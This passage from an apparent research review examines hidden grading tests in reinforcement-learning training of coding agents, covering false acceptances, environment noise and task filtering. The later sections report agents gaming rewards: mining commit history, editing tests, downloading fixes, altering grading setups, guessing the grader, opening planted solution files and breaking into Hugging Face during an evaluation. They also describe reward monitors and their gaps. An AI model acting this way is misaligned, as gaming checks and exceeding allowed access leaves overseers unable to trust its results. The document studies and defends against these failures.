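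This method is stricter than looking for differences from the reference solution. Yao and colleagues note that an earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), confirmed only 28.6% of the differing patches it reviewed as wrong and could not judge most of them. TestJack still relies on a model's reading of the prompt. It also assumes that the official tests check only what the prompt requires, which OpenAI's audits found false for many tasks. TestJack therefore looks only for false acceptances.

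The false-acceptance rate α in the noise formula is the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, which differs from the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. We can estimate α from Yao and colleagues' totals. Of 8,862 attempts, 4,375 failed the official tests and 1,545 passed but were judged wrong. If all the failed attempts were wrong, α would be 1,545 out of 5,920, or about 26%. If some of them were correct, α would be higher. OpenAI's audits do not allow a similar estimate of the false-rejection rate because they count faulty tasks, not rejected solutions.

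Some direct evidence suggests that weak tests harm training. He, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *HardTestGen* that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of short programming problems, are wrong. They built harder tests for contest problems and compared the small model Qwen3-4B trained with those tests to the same model trained on TACO, an existing collection with weaker tests.

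| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Harder tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The differences on a single attempt are small, but the harder tests clearly did better over ten attempts. They also accepted a larger share of correct programs than the existing test sets did on average, so the improvement did not come from rejecting more correct programs.

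### Verdicts that depend on the environment

A test's verdict also depends on the packages, network access and software around it. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by repeating 1,929 recorded evaluations on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The evaluations came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that modifies its own coding agent and uses test results to choose between versions. Ding and colleagues ran each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

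In 23 evaluations (1.2%), all six new runs disagreed with the recorded verdict. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach. Seven followed a change to the official list of required tests. The last seven, all on one Django task, had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine. Only two evaluations gave different results between runs. Rebuilding the software images changed 16 verdicts. None of these differences affected which agent version ranked first.

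Environmental errors therefore seem much rarer than faults in the tests, at least on this benchmark. But the 23 disagreements came from only four tasks, so they would not average out in training on those tasks. SWE-bench Pro may be less stable. When Ding and colleagues reran 112 patches that its official grader had rejected, nine passed every time, for reasons they did not determine.

Restricting the network can create a new unstated requirement. Some graders work offline and store only the packages that the reference solution needs, to make results repeatable and to stop agents from downloading the answer. A correct solution that uses another version of a package fails to build. Ding and colleagues reconstructed a grader of this kind for 11 Go tasks whose reference solutions change a package version. The reference solution passed on all 11. Of 15 other accepted patches on seven of the tasks,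 the grader rejected six, and all six passed once the grader had the packages they needed. Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because the problem was likely to occur in them, so six out of 15 is not a general rate. In a broader sample, switching off the network alone caused no rejections among the 59 Go patches it could have affected, though the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The program that reads the test results can also make mistakes. SWE-bench's original grader used text patterns to find test names in the output, and sometimes recorded a line of description as a test name. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found errors of this kind in the required test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After correcting these errors, they identified 79 accepted patches as wrong.

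### How builders check hidden tests

*CodeMidas* tries to remove unstated requirements before training begins. An agent deletes a feature from a project, works out test inputs from the written requirements, and runs the original code to get the expected results. Each test records which requirement it covers. An agent then reviews every assertion for details the task statement does not support, such as exact wording, incidental order or internal structure, and replaces them with checks of the required behaviour. For the duration parser, the test would require a `ValueError` for "1h30x" but accept any message. If an assertion depends on a private name and no check of behaviour can replace it, the task is rejected. For the pyreverse task, this review would probably produce tests that inspect the finished diagram instead of importing `get_annotation`.

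Reviewing the existing assertions does not reveal missing ones, so to find weak tests a builder also has to list the requirements and look for any that no test covers. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, requires coverage in both directions. The specification, written after the hidden tests, must cover every tested behaviour except where a standard convention settles it, and the tests must exercise everything in the specification. One model reviews the tests against the reference program without seeing the specification. Another compares the specification with the tests without seeing the reference program, so it cannot fill gaps in the specification from the program's code. A third model revises the task to fix the problems they find, which can save tasks that would otherwise be discarded.

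Agreement between models does not guarantee a fair task. BOBA-Bench apparently still has some overly strict or contradictory tests even though several models checked the benchmark, and Cuadron and Gupta say that people have not yet reviewed its specifications. Human reviewers can also miss faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified still contained at least 82 of them after OpenAI reviewed 1,699 problems and dropped 1,199.

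Builders can find further faults by having agents attempt the task without seeing the tests. *CodeMidas* runs four such attempts per task, and a reviewing agent compares each solution with the task statement. The test may be wrong or contain an unstated requirement if a correct solution fails, and it is weak if an incorrect one passes. *E2E-SWE* similarly sorts the failures in trial runs into model errors and defects in the task. These checks can only find faults that an attempt triggers, and they can also reject sound tasks. If the reviewing agent misjudged 5% of solutions and every disagreement with the tests led to rejection, four attempts would eliminate about 19% of sound tasks.

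| Step | What it can catch | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests repeatedly on the original code and the reference solution | Unstable tests and broken environments | Tasks with one unlucky run |
| Compare each assertion with the specification | Wrong tests and unstated requirements | Tasks that can only be tested through private names |
| Look for a test of every requirement | Weak tests | Few tasks, since builders can add tests |
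| Review solutions from blind attempts | Any fault that an attempt triggers | Sound tasks that the reviewer misjudges |
| Drop tasks that every attempt passes or every attempt fails | Tests that are impossible or trivial to pass | Sound tasks that are very hard or very easy |

Repeated runs catch only the more unstable tests. *CodeMidas* requires a test to fail two runs on the starting code and pass four on the reference solution. A test that fails by chance 10% of the time would still pass all four reference runs 66% of the time.

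Filtering tasks by agents' results is easy, but it doesn't distinguish faulty tasks from hard ones. *CodeMidas* keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes discarding any task that a strong model fails to solve within a set number of attempts. Either rule would remove a task that depends on a hidden function name if no agent guessed the name, but would keep it if one did. The Beam developers therefore also have people and automated reviewers read attempts, then repair or remove tasks whose graders require too much or too little.

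### What filtering adds to training

*CodeMidas* ended up with 5,545 tasks. Its developers trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on them with hidden tests and an all-or-nothing reward, which raised the model's score on DeepSWE from 10.0% to 21.7%. They also trained the same model on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the environment checks or the filtering based on agents' attempts.

| Benchmark | Advantage of the 5,545 filtered tasks |
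|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.6 points |
| DeepSWE | 4.6 points |
| CodeMidas's own held-out tasks | 4.5 points |

Training on a random 3,000 of the filtered tasks also gave better results on all three than training on the unfiltered 8,000. Discarding tasks therefore helped here, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from fairer tests, because the filtering also removed leaked solutions, unstable environments and tasks of unsuitable difficulty. The held-out tasks came from the same filtered collection, which may favour the model trained on it.

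During this training, the average number of different checks the model ran after its last edit rose from 2.0 early on to 2.5 late in training. Among attempts at the same held-out task by the same version of the model, those where the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 points more often, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.6. However, more capable attempts may also have included more checks, and there was no comparison run with visible tests. On other benchmarks, the average rose from 2.0 to 2.6 checks on Terminal-Bench but only from 0.93 to 0.99 on ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs.

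## Reports of hidden tests leaking or being sought out

Hiding the grading tests pushes an agent to test its own work only if it cannot access those tests or the reference solution. Developers who have audited their training environments report that agents read the project's history, edit test files and look for the fix online. Agents also try to guess what the grader will check. No sandbox can prevent that, and a good guess may earn more reward than testing the work against the specification.

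### Six reward failures in LEGO-RL

LEGO-RL, which Du and colleagues released in August 2026, trains models inside existing coding harnesses such as Claude Code. While developing it, they found six ways the reward stopped reflecting the agent's work, three of which were shortcuts that agents took.

| What the agent did | How often, before the defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to a single commit while the agent works and restore it before grading |
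| Edited test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to test files |
| Downloaded the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict the network with a firewall that the agent cannot change |

An agent that finds the solution in the version history or online can pass without checking anything, even though the tests are hidden. But these rates don't measure how many rewards agents earned this way. Reading the history is also often legitimate, because developers use it to find out when a bug appeared.

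Downloading the fix was the rarest shortcut, but like false acceptances, it would do the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose 19 of 1,000 rollouts download the fix and all of them pass. If the others pass 5% of the time, they add about 49 successes, so 28% of the rewarded rollouts downloaded the fix. If the others pass 70% of the time, that share falls below 3%.

The other three failures came from the environment. In about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected, the grader itself applied the reference patch, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent did. They removed those tasks. Some graders needed the network, so Du and colleagues packaged everything required for grading with the task. Some repositories had not built completely. The system now reports an incomplete build as a setup failure, because a reward of zero would penalise the agent for a fault in its environment.

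### Training with the defences in place

Du and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three harnesses, using the same 2,699 tasks, and measured its score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Harness | Before training | Best score during training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 |

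These results do not isolate the effect of withholding the tests, because no comparison run left them visible. Each harness had only one training run, and the gains are calculated from the best of many evaluations on the same benchmark. Using the last evaluation of the OpenHands run instead, which scored 68.6%, would reduce its gain to 4.6 points.

The OpenHands agent did check its work more as training went on, with the share of attempts in which it reread a file after changing it rising from 73.6% to 98.1%. Rereading is a weaker check than running a test, but *FrogNano*, whose 4-billion-parameter agent also trained with hidden fail-to-pass tests, reports a change closer to self-testing. On matched attempts at SWE-bench Verified, the share that included a verification step rose from 53.4% before training to 94.3% after it. Among attempts at the same training task, successful ones were 8.1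 percentage points more likely to include a test after the last edit. A hidden grader should produce this pattern, though here too there was no comparison run.

### Shortcuts that still pay

Closing the known leaks does not stop agents from looking for others. Before the analysis in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen developers had removed later commits from the repositories' histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. Their automated review still flagged overfitting to visible tests and six other kinds of behaviour in the training rollouts, 60.0% of which passed.

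| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the grading setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Shaping the patch around the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents searched the commit history in a fifth of rollouts, even though the later commits had been removed. As expected, these rollouts had a slightly lower pass rate. Rollouts in which agents retrieved the solution had a pass rate 12 points above average. These are only associations, since agents may choose different shortcuts on different tasks. But if retrieving the solution raises the pass rate, reinforcement learning will make retrieval more common.

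The developers therefore added a monitor that reduced the reward during training when it found known signs of a shortcut. A reviewing agent regularly searched recent rollouts for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
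| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on the tests, but more than 40% of its passes involved a suspected shortcut. It is unclear how much the models differ in their ability to pass without shortcuts. The first model might have passed some of those tests anyway, so 40.2% may understate its ability. The other model might have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise, so 60.5% may overstate its ability.

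Tests can also leak through the harness, the program that gives an agent its tools and prompts. In *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly rewrote the harness while the agent was being trained. A rewrite could have put the hidden tests into the agent's context, so an automatic gate checked each proposal. An inspection of the five new harnesses accepted in the main run found no access to the tests. In a separate search, the gate rejected all six proposals for trying to restore access. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that six proposals are too few to estimate a general rate, but the rejections show that the designer has to protect the tests from any model that can change what the agent sees.

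### Guessing at the grader

An agent can respond to a hidden grader by trying to predict what it will check. *The Verification Horizon* calls this evaluator-aware patching: deciding on the final patch by reasoning about the benchmark, the hidden tests or the submission process. In one example, an agent was deciding whether to restore a test file that would then fail. It considered whether the grader might have replaced the tests or might run its own. The answer could affect the agent's score but not what the software should do.

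OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be learning how their scorer worked.

Predicting the grader is sometimes harmless. If the hidden tests cover everything in the specification and nothing else, the specification is the best guide to them, and an agent that predicts the grader will run the same checks as one that tests the specification. Their checks will differ when the agent predicting the grader expects the hidden tests to differ from the specification. In the duration task, this could happen in three ways.

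| What the agent expects of the hidden tests | If it tests the specification | If it predicts the grader |
|---|---|---|
| They match the specification | It checks "90s", spaces and invalid input | It checks the same cases |
| They leave out spaces | It still checks spaces | It skips spaces |
| They require a particular error message that the specification omits | It uses any reasonable message | It imitates messages elsewhere in the project |
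| They wrongly expect 0 for "1h30x" | It raises a `ValueError` | It returns 0 |

Imitating the project's messages is harmless and often good practice. But skipping the check for spaces may leave a bug in the parser, and an agent that returns 0 is knowingly breaking the specification.

An agent gains more reward from checking for a mistake when the grader is more likely to test for it. Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of mishandling spaces and is otherwise correct, and a check would find and fix the mistake. The steps it uses lower the expected reward by 0.03. If the hidden tests always cover spaces, fixing the mistake adds 0.20 to the expected reward, so the check is well worth running. If they cover spaces one time in ten, it adds only 0.02, so an agent that maximises reward will skip the check, even though the user would benefit from it equally in both cases.

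Gaps like this are common in at least one training set. *FrogNano* reports that the grading tests covered an average of only 28% to 38% of the requirements in the task description, depending on the batch of tasks. If the agent can't tell which third of the requirements the tests cover, it still gains about 0.07 from the check for spaces, more than it loses by doing the check. An agent that can tell has no reason to check the rest.

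A model can learn from its rewards alone what a grader usually checks, so the tests have to be unpredictable as well as hidden. Testing every requirement would solve the problem. If that is impractical, varying which requirements the tests cover from task to task at least keeps the model from learning which ones it can ignore.

It is unclear how often agents neglect the specification in this way. The rollouts that the Qwen developers' review classed as evaluator-aware passed slightly less often than average, so there is no sign that guessing about the grader helped. An agent may also predict the grader without saying so in its reasoning. Conversely, an agent might reason that hidden tests probably include invalid input and then check it properly, which is what the designer wants. Writing extra tests for requirements that the official tests omit would give a more direct measure, by showing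 whether agents that reason about the grader fail them more often.

### Attempts that could not change the score

Reports of reward hacking may count every attempt or only those that could have worked. The audit in *FrogNano* calls a hack present if the agent attempted it, and effective if it could plausibly have changed the reward. For example, if an agent weakens a test that the grader later replaces with a clean copy, the hack is present but cannot be effective.

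The audit covered 2,499 attempts by the final model, which had unrestricted command-line and network access. Simple rules flagged 546 attempts for suspicious commands, edits or claims, and language models then confirmed 31 of those as hacking, or 1.2% of all attempts. Elsewhere, the paper gives the rate as 2.5% or 3.07%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Most of the flagged attempts were ordinary work, such as debugging with the project's history or adding a regression test. The most common confirmed hack was weakening a test used for grading, but the audit found no effective hacks.

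Blocking a hack also removes the reward for trying it. If weakening a test does not make an agent more likely to pass, reinforcement learning does not favour the attempt. This fits the results for FrogNano, where confirmed attempts stayed at or below about 3% as the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5% over successive rounds of training.

A failed attempt still matters because the same behaviour could work in a less protected environment. For example, an agent might hide a regression by weakening an existing test that the grader does not replace. The designer therefore has to protect the pass-to-pass tests as well as the new ones.

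### Tests left within reach

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often agents open grading files that are left within reach. In each of 89 command-line tasks, they placed the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could open. Software recorded any access to these files, so the count did not depend on a judge's interpretation. They ran five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

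| Model | No warning | Avoid any unintended shortcut | Do not exploit an information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

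The rates without a warning do not necessarily measure cheating. According to a note in the folder, it held reference solutions and the grading tests, but the note did not explicitly forbid reading them, and developers normally read any tests they find. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. For a training environment, though, the agent's intentions make little difference, because the tests are no longer hidden once it has read them.

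The second column is closer to what designers can do in practice, since they can't warn an agent about a leak they haven't discovered. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but they still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the warning than without it. Even the most specific instruction sometimes failed. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files might still allow it to run them.

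With the general warning in place, agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks, and half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. Both patterns are bad for training because agents are most likely to rely on a leak instead of testing their own work on tasks where honest successes are rare, and they often do so before they have written much code to test.

The rates also depend heavily on the kind of shortcut available. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, where the visible tests contradict the specification, but on at most 2% of those in *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*. A low rate on one kind of shortcut is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't take another.

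### Cases that nobody detects

These counts leave out hacks the researchers had no way of seeing. Roth and colleagues recorded only access to the files they had planted, so they describe their rates as a lower bound. In the FrogNano audit, the judges never saw the 1,953 attempts that the rules had passed. If 1% of those contained a hack, the total would rise from 31 to about 51. Du and colleagues say their defences address the failures they observed and do not guarantee protection against others.

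Logs don't reveal every leak, because an agent may remember a public fix from its original training and reproduce it without running any suspicious commands. Published reports are also a selective sample, since they come from developers who looked for leaks and chose to describe them. The reports show that leaks happen and which defences stop the known ones, but not how common leaks are across training environments.

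A developer could get a rough estimate of how much a monitor misses by planting a known leak in a separate set of test environments, logging every access to it, and checking what share the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 80% of the planted cases and had flagged 40 genuine ones in training, the true number in training might be about 50. That estimate would be too low if agents' own shortcuts are harder to recognise than the planted one.
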